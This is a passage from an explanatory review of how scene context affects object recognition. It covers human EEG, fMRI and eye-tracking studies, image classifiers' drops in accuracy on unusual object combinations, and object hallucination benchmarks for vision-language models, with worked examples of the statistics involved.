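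The timing of the N300/N400 implies that by about 250 milliseconds, the brain has processed enough of both the object and the scene for the mismatch to affect its response. It does not show whether the scene changed how people saw the object. Many researchers link the N300 to difficulty identifying the object and the N400 to relating an identified object to its surroundings, which would make the N300 evidence that the scene affects perception. But Coco and colleagues point out that the two responses overlap strongly on the scalp and may be impossible to tell apart there. Without a neutral baseline, a larger negative response could also reflect less processing of the expected object rather than extra processing of the odd one.

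In most of these experiments, people had to keep their eyes still, and the object was large or near the centre. Coco and colleagues let people look around while recording their EEG, and aligned the recordings with individual fixations. When the scene appeared, the EEG did not differ measurably between congruent and incongruent objects. A difference did emerge in recordings aligned with the fixation before the first look at the object. It began about 372 milliseconds after that fixation started, when the eyes had usually been on the object for only about 132 milliseconds. Since the response normally takes at least 200 milliseconds to appear, people had probably begun to process the mismatch before they looked directly at the object.

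That calculation is approximate because the statistical method does not give exact starting times. People might also have seen the object's colour and outline before looking directly at it, which could have sped up recognition once they did. Still, the EEG and the eye movements both indicate that people can detect the mismatch from a distance after looking around, but not as soon as the scene appears.

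### How the brain uses a scene to clarify an object

Event-related potentials show roughly when the brain responds to a mismatch but are poor at showing where. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows the location much more precisely by tracking changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity by several seconds.

Brandman and Peelen (2017) used fMRI to study how people's brains respond to degraded objects that are hard to recognise alone but easy to recognise in their original scenes. They trained a computer program to tell living things from non-living ones using activity patterns in brain regions that respond strongly to objects. The program classified degraded objects much better when people saw them in their scenes. The scenes alone did not produce the same patterns, so the improvement exceeded the sum of the separate responses to object and scene. In recordings of the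 brain's magnetic fields, which measure timing much more precisely than fMRI, the benefit peaked 320 milliseconds after the picture appeared, about 100 milliseconds later than the peak for clear objects.

This delay suggests that the brain processes the scene first and then uses it to clarify the object. Wischnewski and Peelen (2021) tested that order by disrupting brain regions with brief magnetic pulses. Pulses to a region that specialises in scenes, 160 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared, interfered with recognising degraded objects in scenes. Pulses to a region that specialises in objects did so at 260 to 300 milliseconds. Neither effect was as strong when people had to recognise clear objects without a scene.

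These two studies provide stronger evidence than most naming experiments that a scene affects how people process an object, and not only which answer they choose. The pulses show that activity in the scene region contributes causally to recognition. Both studies also included a comparison without a scene. However, they tested only degraded objects in fitting scenes, and only broad categories, so they do not show whether a kitchen helps people see a clearly visible cup or how the brain resolves a conflict between an object and its scene.

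### Searching for an object that doesn't fit

*Blending into naturalistic scenes* (Salsano, Petro and colleagues, 2025) reports an fMRI study of 71 adults who searched photographs of indoor scenes. On each trial, a person read a word such as "plate", then saw a scene for four seconds and pressed a button to show whether the plate was on the left or the right. In 60 of the 120 photographs, the object did not belong in the room.

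People found nearly all the objects whether or not they fit the scene, but they were slightly faster when the object did not fit (1,362 milliseconds against 1,402). Objects that fit produced more activity in the dorsal frontoparietal network, a set of regions that directs attention according to a person's goals, as well as in visual areas and the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain. No region was significantly more active for objects that did not fit. Salsano and colleagues conclude that people have to search harder for objects that fit because they blend into the scene, while objects that do not fit stand out.

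The difference of 40 milliseconds is small, and it goes against most research on visual search. Williams and Castelhano report that people generally find congruent objects more efficiently, because seeing a kitchen helps them guess where a plate will be. Salsano and colleagues also showed each object in only one scene, so the incongruent objects were different from the congruent ones and may have been easier to find for other reasons. The greater activity could come partly from longer searches, since the analysis used the same timing for every trial however long the search took.

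When Rémy and colleagues showed scenes for a tenth of a second in 2014, incongruent objects produced more activity in frontal regions and in part of the parahippocampal cortex, a region involved in processing scenes. The finding above therefore does not mean that incongruent objects generally produce less brain activity. People may have trouble making sense of the object when they glimpse it quickly, whereas the difficulty in a search may be finding it.

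### Noticing a mismatch and looking again

Most of these effects do not show up in accuracy. Salsano and colleagues' participants were right on 97% of trials with congruent objects and 98% with incongruent ones. Coco and colleagues' participants scored 85% with both kinds of object, even though their eye movements and brain responses differed between the two.

Noticing that an object does not belong is a separate ability from naming it. Under the odds rule, the clearly visible drill in the bathroom had final odds of 50 to 1, even though the room made a hair dryer more likely. A slightly blurred drill on a neutral background could have the same odds, so the final odds do not show whether the object conflicted with the scene. A viewer who notices the mismatch must have registered that conflict as well as the object's identity.

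The N300/N400 and the longer gazes suggest that people's brains register an object that does not belong, but neither measure shows that people are aware of it. Biederman and colleagues' participants showed awareness directly by reporting most violations after a glimpse. However, people searching a scene often miss a target that is far too large for it.

Looking again helps because it adds evidence about the object. The first glimpse of the blurred drill left odds of 10 to 1 for the hair dryer. Suppose the viewer moves closer and gets new, independent evidence that favours "drill" by 100 to 1. The odds become 100 ÷ 10, or 10 to 1 for the drill. If the object had been a hair dryer that looked the same at first, a closer look would probably have confirmed it. Because the first glimpses were identical, no way of weighing them against the room could have got both objects right.

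An ordinary image classifier processes a picture once and returns a label, so its accuracy does not measure either ability. But researchers have looked for signs of a similar response in the attention patterns of vision-language models.

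## How far do image classifiers and detectors depend on an object's surroundings?

Networks trained on labelled photographs usually learn to use the scene because it helps them choose the right label. Training lowers a penalty, usually −ln P, where P is the probability the network gives the correct label. The penalty depends only on this probability, so a network can lower it by using evidence from the grass around a cow just as it can by using evidence from the cow itself.

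Suppose, with invented numbers, that cows and seals are equally common in the training photographs, and that nine in ten cows stand on grass while nine in ten seals lie on a beach. In blurred photographs, the animal's own pixels favour one answer by 3 to 1, so a network that ignored the scene would be right 75% of the time. The scene favours one animal by 9 to 1, which outweighs the pixels whenever the two disagree. A network that multiplied the two odds would therefore be right 90% of the time, but it would label every blurred cow on a beach a seal.

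Training rewards a network for using the scene even when the photographs are clear. If the pixels favour an answer by 99 to 1, the scene never changes that answer, but using it still lowers the average penalty from 0.056 to 0.039, mostly by making the network less confident in the rare cases where the pixels are misleading. An ordinary test set barely penalises reliance on the scene, because its photographs come from the same kind of source as the training photographs and unusual pairings, such as cows on beaches, are just as rare in it.

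### Early tests with unusual backgrounds

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial labelling system on photographs of cows. It recognised cows in a pasture, but for cows on a beach it returned labels such as "water" and "seashore". The researchers then trained a classifier on photographs from 10 motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of animals in new photographs from those cameras and 41% in photographs from nine other cameras in the region. Cropping the photographs to the animals cut the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations. Detectors, which only had to find the animals, lost less accuracy at the new locations.

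In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from other photographs. Networks recognised the objects less often on random backgrounds than on backgrounds from photographs of the same kind of object. Both sets contained pasted objects, so editing flaws alone could not explain the difference. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested CLIP on a collection called CounterAnimal. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it contains unedited photographs of 45 kinds of animal against common backgrounds and uncommon ones, such as grass for polar bears. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every CLIP model from the original study scored more than 5 points lower on the uncommon backgrounds.

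### Measuring how unusual a combination is

In *Stranger Things*, Siddhartha Gairola and colleagues test whether newer models still have this weakness. They needed a way to decide which objects are typical companions. Simply counting shared photographs would not work, because people appear with almost everything and toasters with almost nothing. They used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two objects appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

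NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))] ÷ −log P(a, b)

P(a) is the share of photographs that contain object a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. The score is 1 if the two always appear together, 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts, and −1 if they never appear together.

In an invented collection of 1,000 photographs, 20 contain a toaster, 50 a microwave and 500 a car. One photograph would be expected by chance to contain both a toaster and a microwave, since 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. If 10 do, a share of 0.01, the pair is ten times as common as expected. The top of the fraction is then log 10 = 1 (in base 10) and the bottom is −log 0.01 = 2, so the score is 0.5. For a toaster and a car, 10 photographs would be expected by chance. If only one contains both, the score is −1 ÷ 3, or about −0.33.

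Gairola and colleagues calculated these scores from 117,266 training photographs in COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. Five raters, who saw only the names of each pair of objects, estimated how often the two occur in the same scene. Their estimates put the pairs in much the same order as the scores did (a rank correlation of 0.81).

For each kind of object, the researchers labeled the highest-scoring 20% of its companions typical and the lowest-scoring 20% atypical. They then used these labels to sort COCO's separate test photographs. A photograph of a toaster, for example, counted as typical if it contained at least one typical companion and no atypical ones, and as atypical if it contained at least one atypical companion and no typical ones. Typical photographs were about nine times as common, so the researchers discarded most of them to leave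 similar numbers of both for each kind of object.

### The typicality gap in real photographs

All the models in the next table scored lower on the atypical photographs.

| Model | Task | Typicality gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, larger version | Detects objects from a fixed list | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO | Detects objects that the user names | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 with a new final layer | Lists the objects in an image | 8.6 |
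| Co-DINO, smaller version | Detects objects from a fixed list | 9.5 |
| CLIP | Matches images to words | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP | Matches images to words | 11.0 |

The scores combine how many objects a model finds with how many of its answers are correct, but the formula differs between tasks. Readers can therefore compare scores only within a task, such as those of the two versions of Co-DINO. The table does not show that CLIP depends on context more than Grounding DINO does.

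The sizes of the gaps are uncertain. The atypical set has only 389 photographs covering 64 kinds of object, and 28 of those kinds have fewer than three photographs each. The gap also depends on the cutoffs used to define typical and atypical. For a standard version of Co-DINO, it was 9.2 points between the most and least typical fifths, but 4.9 points between the most and least typical tenths. If unusual companions alone caused the gap, the more extreme comparison should have produced a larger one. Different cutoffs select different photographs, so chance differences between small sets may explain much of this variation.

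Gairola and colleagues also redrew the sets using scores from another image collection, Objects365. Every model they retested still had a gap, but it was 0.5 to 3.9 points smaller. Some but not all of the original gap therefore reflects patterns specific to COCO's photographs.

### Adding more unusual companions

Real photographs do not include every combination of objects, and researchers cannot add companion objects to them one at a time, so Gairola and colleagues generated the scenes of STRANGE-Bench. A program chose the objects by their NPMI scores, and a language model usually planned where to put them and wrote a caption. An image generator drew the scene from the caption, and another program outlined each object. Fewer than half of the scenes passed the automatic checks.

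The scenes without companions provide a baseline. They show one object against either a natural or an unusual background.

| Network | Companions | Score, typical scene | Score, atypical scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, smaller version | None | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Co-DINO, smaller version | Four | 85.5 | 77.3 |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned | None | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned | Four | 88.6 | 48.0 |

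DINOv3 is a vision transformer that learned from about 1.7 billion unlabelled images. The researchers then fine-tuned it by training the whole network on COCO's labels. An unusual background did not lower this network's score, but four atypical companion objects almost halved it. Typical companions gave no measurable improvement over an object alone, so the gap between typical and atypical companions looks like interference from the atypical ones. Typical companions may still help in a way the scores hide, because the scores count every object in the scene, and five objects are harder to label completely than one.

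Part of DINOv3's large drop may also come from how it was scored. An object counted as recognized only if DINOv3 gave it a probability of at least 0.5. Unusual accompanying objects can push a correct label just below that threshold even when it still ranks above most other labels. Co-DINO's score depends on how it ranks its detections, with no fixed threshold. A detector also has to label what is inside each box, which may make it less dependent on the rest of the picture.

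An object's position relative to its companions made no measurable difference to DINOv3. Some pairs nearly always have the same arrangement in COCO, such as a rider above a horse, but STRANGE-Bench places objects without regard to their usual arrangement. A network that relied on arrangement should have had more trouble with these pairs than with others, and DINOv3 did not. By contrast, Biederman and colleagues found that wrong positions hurt people's recognition more than wrong scenes did. However, the DINOv3 test covered only 86 pairs and did not compare the same pair in right and wrong arrangements.

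### More data and larger models

Gairola and colleagues compared networks of the same size and found larger typicality gaps in those trained on more images, even though more images include more unusual combinations. Averaged over STRANGE-Bench scenes with zero to four companions, the gap was 10.8 points for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, and 14.7 for OpenCLIP, which was trained on 2 billion. Three generations of DINO, each trained on more images than the last, had gaps of 19.3, 21.5 and 23.9 points.

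One reason may be that a larger collection from the same kinds of source adds more of the usual pairings of objects and settings along with the unusual ones. More photographs of toasters in kitchens strengthen the evidence that toasters belong there. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of data, because OpenCLIP's images came from a different collection than CLIP's, and the DINO generations also differ in how they were trained.

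Making a network larger without changing its training data reduced the gap, from 16.5 to 11.0 points between the smallest and largest versions of OpenCLIP and from 28.1 to 19.8 for DINOv3. Most of OpenCLIP's improvement came before the largest size. *From What to How* (2025) similarly found that larger versions of CLIP were better at telling real examples of a label from pictures that merely contained things associated with it. Larger networks may extract better evidence about the object itself, in which case the same contextual prior would change fewer of their answers.

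### People and a classifier on the same scenes

The image generator might draw objects less well in unusual scenes, such as a giraffe next to a toaster. To check this, Gairola and colleagues showed volunteers 200 scenes and asked them to list every kind of object they could identify. Half of the scenes showed an object alone against a natural background, and the other half showed it with one or two other objects, chosen where possible from kinds that never appear with it in COCO's training photographs.

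The volunteers listed the main object in 98.3% of the ordinary scenes and 97.3% of the unusual ones, while the fine-tuned DINOv3 dropped from 98% to 67%. The unusual scenes contained more objects, but this explains little of the difference. In the full benchmark, the same network scored 89.2 when the main object appeared with two objects that typically accompany it, and 62.6 on the scenes with never-seen combinations.

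The volunteers saw an early version of the benchmark, which made one attempt at drawing each scene and used fewer automatic checks. The released version should contain fewer drawing errors, so the change probably does not weaken the result, but nobody repeated the test on the released scenes. The averages include only three volunteers' answers.

Gairola and colleagues don't report a viewing time or time limit, so the volunteers may have studied each scene for as long as they liked. Davenport and Potter's participants saw each scene for only 80 milliseconds, and their accuracy fell by 14 points when an object did not fit the scene. The free-listing test therefore shows that the objects were recognisable to someone who could look carefully, but it doesn't show that people ignore context when they see a scene briefly.

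### Moving an object further from its background

In most tests, an object either fits its scene or does not. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied the degree of mismatch. They took 1,137 photographs from ImageNet, a collection in which each photograph has one of 1,000 labels. They removed the labelled object from each, filled the hole with an image-editing program, and pasted in cut-out objects of 918 kinds. The main experiment used 260 of these backgrounds and almost 954,000 combinations.

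To measure distance, they used the final step of an image classifier. The classifier summarises a picture as a list of numbers and compares it with a stored list for each label. Labels that the network treats as similar have lists that point in similar directions. The distance between two labels is:

distance = 1 − cos θ

θ is the angle between their lists. The distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The researchers rescaled the distances from ten classifiers, averaged them, and ranked all the labels by distance from the background's original object. For a background that originally contained a hen, the closest objects are other birds.

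They then tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. Every model became gradually less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the 25 closest labels and the 25 most distant, with an average fall of 14.5.

Bersch and colleagues also tested objects and backgrounds separately. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower for cut-out objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds than for the original photographs. Some of that loss may come from the unfamiliar look of the images, as with any blank baseline.

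When the object was removed from the picture, six representative models still named it correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Zhu and colleagues had already shown this for networks trained only on backgrounds, but these six models had ordinary training. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 labels nearest to the missing object, nearly nine times as many as in a comparison with shuffled labels. Others, such as "seashore" for an empty coast, were reasonable descriptions of the picture.

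### When greater distance does not reduce accuracy

The decline is an average over 260 backgrounds. On 76 of them, accuracy tended to rise as objects became more distant, and on 25 of those the trend was strong. Declines were more common with natural scenes, and rises with rooms, roads and other human settings. Bersch and colleagues suggest that human settings hold a wider variety of objects and so create weaker expectations, but they did not test this. Weaker expectations could explain why accuracy would stay the same as distance increased, but for it to rise, the nearby objects must also be harder to recognise than the distant ones.

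The definition of distance may contribute, because it compares the new object with the one it replaced, not with the scene. An object can therefore have a high distance and still fit its background. For example, a keyboard and a mug both belong on a desk, but a classifier may not treat them as similar.

These distances don't use human ratings, and the steady decline disappears under other definitions of distance. When the researchers ranked the same images by how similarly CLIP represents the labels' names, accuracy fell at first but ended higher than it started. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve when they used distances from WordNet, a dictionary that organises words into a tree of categories, or a measure that compared example photographs of each kind of object. The results do not support the general claim that recognition gets worse as an object becomes less related in meaning to its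 scene.

Accuracy also fell with distance for models that played no part in defining it, which reduces the concern that the test is circular because classifiers both define the distance and take the test. It also fell when the distances came from three networks that had first learned without labels, although the researchers then used ImageNet labels to train a final layer on each. One explanation is that a background pushes the network's summary of the image towards the label that background usually accompanies. This would also help labels with similar stored lists and hurt labels whose lists point in other directions. If so, distances between stored lists would predict errors better than distances between words.

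### Losing the object inside a vision transformer

A wrong answer could mean that the network never detected the object, or that it detected the object but gave more weight to other evidence. To tell these apart, Bersch and colleagues looked inside ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, using 75,000 of their composite images.

ViT-B/16 has twelve layers and divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. It also has a class token, an extra description that belongs to no patch and gathers information from all of them. After the last layer, the network compares the class token with the stored list for each label and outputs the label that matches best, so the patch descriptions affect the answer only through the class token.

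The researchers also applied that last comparison to the patches. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which label the network would choose if it used a given patch's description as its summary of the whole picture. They counted an object as detected if at least 20 of the 196 patches gave its label after the last layer.

The network labelled 57.2% of the images correctly. In another 14.1%, about a third of its errors, at least 20 patches pointed to the right label but the network gave a wrong one. Bersch and colleagues call these cases "found-but-lost". In 98.7% of them, the right label was among the network's top five predictions, typically in second place.

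The patches and the class token developed together until near the end of the network. The number of patches pointing to the object grew from about 2 to 142 in images that the network recognised easily, but reached only about 54 in found-but-lost images. At the last layer, the patches in found-but-lost images kept moving towards the object's label, but the class token moved away. A measure of how close the class token's preferred label was to the correct one fell from about 48% to 23%.

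A patch that points to the object may not show it. The cut-out objects covered about 10% of the picture on average, or roughly 20 patches, so most of the 142 patches must have received the information from elsewhere. The logit lens also applies the final comparison to descriptions that the network was not trained to classify. It therefore shows that a patch's description contains information about the object, but not that the network could easily have used it.

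Found-but-lost cases also don't explain most of the decline with distance, because they became only modestly more common as the mismatch increased. Most of the additional errors came from images in which fewer than 20 patches pointed to the object. Unfitting backgrounds therefore seem mainly to prevent the object's identity from spreading through the network at all.

To find out whether the lost answers were recoverable, the researchers wrote a rule that sometimes replaces the network's first choice with its second. The rule makes the swap only if three conditions hold:

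- The two labels have nearly equal scores.
- The patches that point to the second label form a tighter cluster, as they might around a real object.
- The two labels are far apart in the distance measure, which avoids swaps between similar things such as two breeds of dog.

The rule corrected 4,705 errors, 4,277 of them found-but-lost cases, and made 456 correct answers wrong, for a net accuracy gain of 5.7 points. This gain is in-sample, because the researchers chose the rule's settings using the same 75,000 images. With the same settings, four other vision transformers gained between 0.9 and 1.9 points. One of them averages its patches instead of using a class token, yet it had found-but-lost errors about as often, so the class token alone cannot be the cause. Bersch and colleagues present the rule as a diagnostic tool, not as a way to fix the network.

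### Does falling accuracy prove a shortcut?

Pasting flaws, the most obvious alternative explanation, seem to explain little of the decline in Bersch and colleagues' composites. They chose each object's size and position at random, so those properties hardly differed between close and distant object-background pairs. Of the 18 properties they checked, the size of the object's bounding box had the largest effect, and it could account for only about 0.4 of the 14.5 points. Sharp edges around the cut-outs also made almost no difference to the trend.

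Differences between objects mattered more, because some cut-outs are hard to recognise anywhere and these appeared somewhat more often at large distances. After adjusting for the difficulty of each object and background, and for size and position, the researchers still found a decline of 9.9 points. The raw figure therefore overstates the effect, but most of it remains. Random placement also leaves many objects floating or sitting in impossible positions at every distance, which could lower all the scores without causing the decline.

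In STRANGE-Bench, the typical scale of objects was nearly the same in typical and atypical scenes with the same number of companions. People also gave the two kinds of scene similar ratings for drawing quality. These checks, together with the free-listing test, make it unlikely that poor drawings caused DINOv3's losses.

Unedited photographs avoid the flaws of drawn or pasted images, but the effect of their backgrounds is harder to isolate. A new wildlife camera also changes the lighting, the viewing angle and the distance to the animals, which may be why Beery and colleagues' classifier still performed poorly on cropped images. CounterAnimal has a similar problem. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* masked out the background for CLIP models, and for some of them the gap hardly changed. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the loss on CounterAnimal to differences in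 viewpoint, size and confusable species. A polar bear on grass may be in an unusual pose or further from the camera, so a lower score does not by itself show that the grass caused the errors.

A drop in performance caused by the background does not by itself show context bias, because the odds rule also misclassifies some misplaced objects when its prior is accurate. In Bersch and colleagues' composites, almost any object can appear on any background, so relying on the background is a shortcut. But the drop does not show whether the networks gave the background too much weight for the photographs they were trained on.

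The case for context bias is stronger in STRANGE-Bench. The volunteers' answers show that the objects were easy to recognise with a careful look. A version of DINOv3 trained on unusual combinations also recognised 97% of the objects that the standard version often missed, so the pictures contained enough information about the objects for a network of that design to recognise them. COCO also makes some combinations look rarer than they are. In the benchmark's main set of never-seen combinations, 82% of the pairings with the main object are absent from COCO's training photographs, but only 36% are absent from the 1.7 million photographs in Objects365. A network that treats combinations missing from COCO as nearly impossible has learned too strong a prior, much like the system in the bathroom example that had hardly ever seen a drill there.

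## What do vision-language models do when an object does not fit its scene?

Researchers can ask a vision-language model about any object, which lets them distinguish two errors. The model can miss an unexpected object that is present, or it can report an expected object that is absent (object hallucination). *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each from GPT-5. In a photograph of an office, GPT-5 found the computer mouse but not the train. On a baseball field, it correctly answered that there was no car but reported a ball that was not there.

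The odds rule can produce both errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds against a train in an office are 200 to 1 and the pixels favour a train by 50 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 1 against, so the answer is "no". On a baseball field, the odds for a ball might be 10 to 1. A ball is small and easy to overlook, so not seeing one might only halve the odds, to 5 to 1, and the answer is still "yes".

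A test has to count both misses and false alarms, as it does with people. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision (2024) answered "no" to every question in Li and colleagues' benchmark, so it never reported an absent object but missed every object that was present.

### From POPE to ORIC

The best-known test of object hallucination, POPE (2023), has models answer questions such as "Is there a bottle in the image?" about 500 photographs from COCO, whose labels supply the answers. Some questions are about absent objects that often appear alongside things in the photograph, so POPE tests whether models wrongly report objects that would suit the scene. But Li and colleagues point out that the objects in its questions generally suit the scene, so it rarely tests whether models miss objects that are out of place.

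POPE also no longer separates good models from each other. In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) call it increasingly saturated. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5, Qwen3-VL-8B (2025), InternVL3-9B (2025) and LLaVA-1.6-13B (2024) all scored between 88 and 89.

These scores are macro F1, which averages a score for the "yes" questions and one for the "no" questions. For "yes", the formula is:

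F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of present objects that the model reports, and precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are right. The score for "no" answers is calculated the same way. When half the questions are about present objects and half are about absent ones, random guessing gives a macro F1 of about 50, and answering "no" every time gives 33.

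Li and colleagues first took 50 easy POPE questions about objects that suited their scenes. For each photograph, they wrote a second question with the same correct answer but a different object. For a baseball field, they replaced "Is there a baseball bat in the image?" with a question about a vehicle, which was also there. For a field with a cow, they replaced a question about a truck with one about a sheep, and neither was there. Four models scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and about 58 to 61 on the new ones.

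This fall is large, but its exact size is uncertain because, with 50 questions, a score near 60 has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The researchers also wrote the new questions by hand. The sheep question tests more than context, because a model might mistake the cow for a sheep just from the cow's appearance.

The full ORIC-Bench benchmark has 2,000 questions about COCO photographs. To find unexpected objects, a program ranks the objects in a photograph by area and sets aside the smaller half. GPT-5 then gets only the names of the larger objects and predicts whether each smaller one is likely to be there. The objects it predicts are unlikely become questions whose correct answer is "yes". To find expected but absent objects, the program looks up the most similar other photograph, and CLIP rates how well the name of each absent object matches it. The best matches, such as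 an oven for a kitchen without one, become questions whose correct answer is "no".

Qwen3-VL-8B scored highest, at 79.6, followed by GPT-5 at 78.6. Both scored about 88 on POPE, so they dropped around 9 or 10 points, far less than on the 50 paired questions. GPT-5 may have been at a slight disadvantage, because its own wrong guesses determined which present objects the test asked about.

Models with similar overall scores made different errors:

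| Model | Present objects missed | Absent objects reported | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 25% | 15% | 79.6 |
| InternVL3-9B (2025) | 28% | 18% | 76.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B (2024) | 19% | 32% | 74.4 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (2024) | 8% | 45% | 72.5 |
| GLM-4v-9B (2024) | 62% | 8% | 62.0 |

For Grounding DINO, the researchers counted any detection with a confidence of at least 0.25 as a "yes". A higher cutoff would have made it miss more objects and report fewer absent ones. The language models have no such visible setting, but they also differ in how readily they answer "yes". This readiness may therefore affect whether a model mostly misses objects or mostly reports absent ones as much as its use of the scene does.

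### Is the scene responsible for the errors?

Li and colleagues conclude that incongruity, not object size, is the main cause of the lower scores. Size is an obvious alternative explanation because they chose the objects that were present from the smaller half of the objects in each photograph. In ORIC-Bench, 45% of these objects are small and 14% are large, compared with 28% and 37% in POPE.

The paper gives each model's recall for small, medium and large objects, which allows a rough correction for object size. GPT-5 found about 88% of the present objects on POPE and 71% on ORIC-Bench. If its recall at each size had been the same as on POPE, it would have found about 85% on ORIC-Bench, so the different mixture of sizes explains about 3 points of the 17-point drop. Qwen3-VL-8B found 89% on POPE and 75% on ORIC-Bench, where it would have found 86% with its POPE recall at each size.

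This correction is incomplete because the three size bands are coarse. The smallest covers everything below 24 by 24 pixels, and ORIC-Bench's objects may be smaller than POPE's even within that band. They may also be partly hidden more often.

Another test compared randomly chosen objects with objects that GPT-5 had rejected as unlikely, all of them present in the images. Qwen3-VL-8B found 83% of the random objects and 74% of the unlikely ones, while GPT-5 found 82% and 72%. Some of this gap of 9 or 10 points could again reflect size, if the random objects were larger.

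The models also make errors about absent objects, which size cannot explain. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered "no" for 97% of absent objects chosen at random but only 84% of those selected using CLIP, and GPT-5 fell from 96% to 84%. However, CLIP rates the whole photograph, so it can give a name a high score because something in the picture looks like that object. CLIP also has its own typicality gap. The selected objects are therefore a mixture of things the scene suggests and things that resemble what is there.

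The researchers checked 300 questions by hand and found six with a wrong label or no real incongruity. They rated 169 of the rest as strongly incongruous and 125 as borderline. Expectations from the scene probably cause many of the errors, but the benchmark does not show that they alone cause the drop.

### Training on 600 questions

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions of the same type, using photographs that are not in the benchmark. The model wrote eight answers to each question. Each answer earned one point for being correct and one for following the required format, and training made an answer more likely if it scored above the average of the eight.

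The model's macro F1 rose from 79.6 to 82.8. Most of the improvement came from fewer hallucinations, with reports of absent objects falling from 15% to 10%. The share of unexpected objects it missed hardly changed, from 25% to 24%. These results are consistent with training mainly making the model less likely to say "yes" to plausible objects, without helping it detect unexpected ones, such as a train in an office.

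The training also raised the model's score from 87.5 to 90.5 on 200 questions from AMBER, another hallucination test. Its score on 200 HallusionBench questions about illusions and figures stayed at about 70. Li and colleagues did not train a second copy of the model on 600 ordinary questions for comparison, so some of the improvement could come from practising yes/no questions of any kind.

### Naming an object that replaces another

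Yes/no questions name the object, which may itself bias a model towards finding it. Merlo and colleagues avoided this in COOCo by giving the model a bounding box and asking what was inside. They also varied how badly the object fit the scene. For each photograph, they scored possible replacements by how close their names were in meaning to the scene's name, then used an image-editing program to insert objects with high, medium or low relatedness. The replacements were roughly the same real-world size as the original object. The final collection has 18,395 images.

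Six vision-language models from 2023 to 2025, including Molmo-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged about 80% accuracy for the original objects, 50% for highly related replacements and 40% for the other replacements.

Most of this drop has little to do with whether the object fits the scene. For example, the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model (2024), with half a billion parameters, named 83.7% of the original objects and 85.5% when the editor had replaced them with others of the same kind, so editing alone did not make objects harder to name. Accuracy fell by about 34 points, to 51.8%, when the replacement was a different object that was highly related to the scene, even though there was little or no mismatch. Going from high to low relatedness lowered accuracy by only another 14 points.

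Object names are a likely reason for the first, larger loss. The original objects are everyday things, such as laptops, that are labelled thousands of times in COCO. The replacements come from a much longer list and include rarer things, which a model may recognise but call something else. An answer counts as correct only if CLIP represents it as very similar to the expected name, so "SUV" is accepted for a car but "truck" is not. The image editor may also draw rare objects less well, or distort them to fit the original object's space.

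To check for such problems, Merlo and colleagues used VISIONS, a set of unedited indoor photographs by Allegretti, D'Innocenzo and Coco. People rated how well each object fits its scene. LLaVA-OneVision named 37.9% of fitting objects and 22.7% of unfitting ones. This 15-point gap is close to the 14-point gap between high and low relatedness in COOCo, so the effect of fit does not seem to come from editing. Using the names people most often gave the objects, instead of the official labels, changed fewer than 3% of the scores.

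### Adding noise to the object or the scene

Merlo and colleagues conclude that a scene helps models name an object that fits it when the object is hard to see, and distracts them from an object that doesn't fit. The next table gives LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy with noise at half strength.

| Pictures | All clear | Only scene noisy | Only object noisy | All noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COOCo, original object | 83.7% | 88.9% | 44.3% | 47.4% |
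| COOCo, unrelated object | 37.6% | 37.3% | 4.2% | 9.7% |
| VISIONS, fitting object | 37.9% | 30.6% | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| VISIONS, unfitting object | 22.7% | 20.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The last two columns compare the same noisy objects with and without a clear scene. For unrelated objects in COOCo, a clear scene interfered, lowering accuracy from 9.7% to 4.2%. When the objects were clear, removing the scene made no difference. The odds rule predicts this pattern.

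The evidence for facilitation is weaker. In COOCo, a clear scene did not help this model name original objects under half-strength noise. Under full-strength noise it helped slightly (22.8% against 20.0%), as it did on average across all six models. In VISIONS, a clear scene raised accuracy for noisy fitting objects from 4.5% to 7.3%, but with only 330 photographs of each kind, that is a rise from 15 correct answers to 24. The two figures for noisy unfitting objects represent four correct answers and two.

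The first row also shows that half-strength noise over the scene made the original objects easier to name, the opposite of what we would expect if the scene were helping. The likely reason is that these models get the box as coordinates in the question and have to find that part of the picture, which is easier when it is the only clear patch. This would hide some of the help from a fitting scene and exaggerate the harm from an unfitting one. It also complicates the researchers' finding that, averaged over all six models, accuracy on unrelated objects rose steadily as the scene became noisier.

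The content of LLaVA-OneVision's answers is further evidence that the model relies on the scene when the object is hard to make out. With noise over the object, its correct answers were closer in meaning to the name of the scene than they were without noise, so they were more often things that someone could have guessed from the scene.

### Attention to objects that do not fit

People look longer at an object that does not fit its scene, even when they name it as accurately as any other. Merlo and colleagues looked for something similar in LLaVA-OneVision's attention, the weights that set how much each part of the picture contributes while the model produces a name. For each layer, they divided the attention on the object by the attention on everything else.

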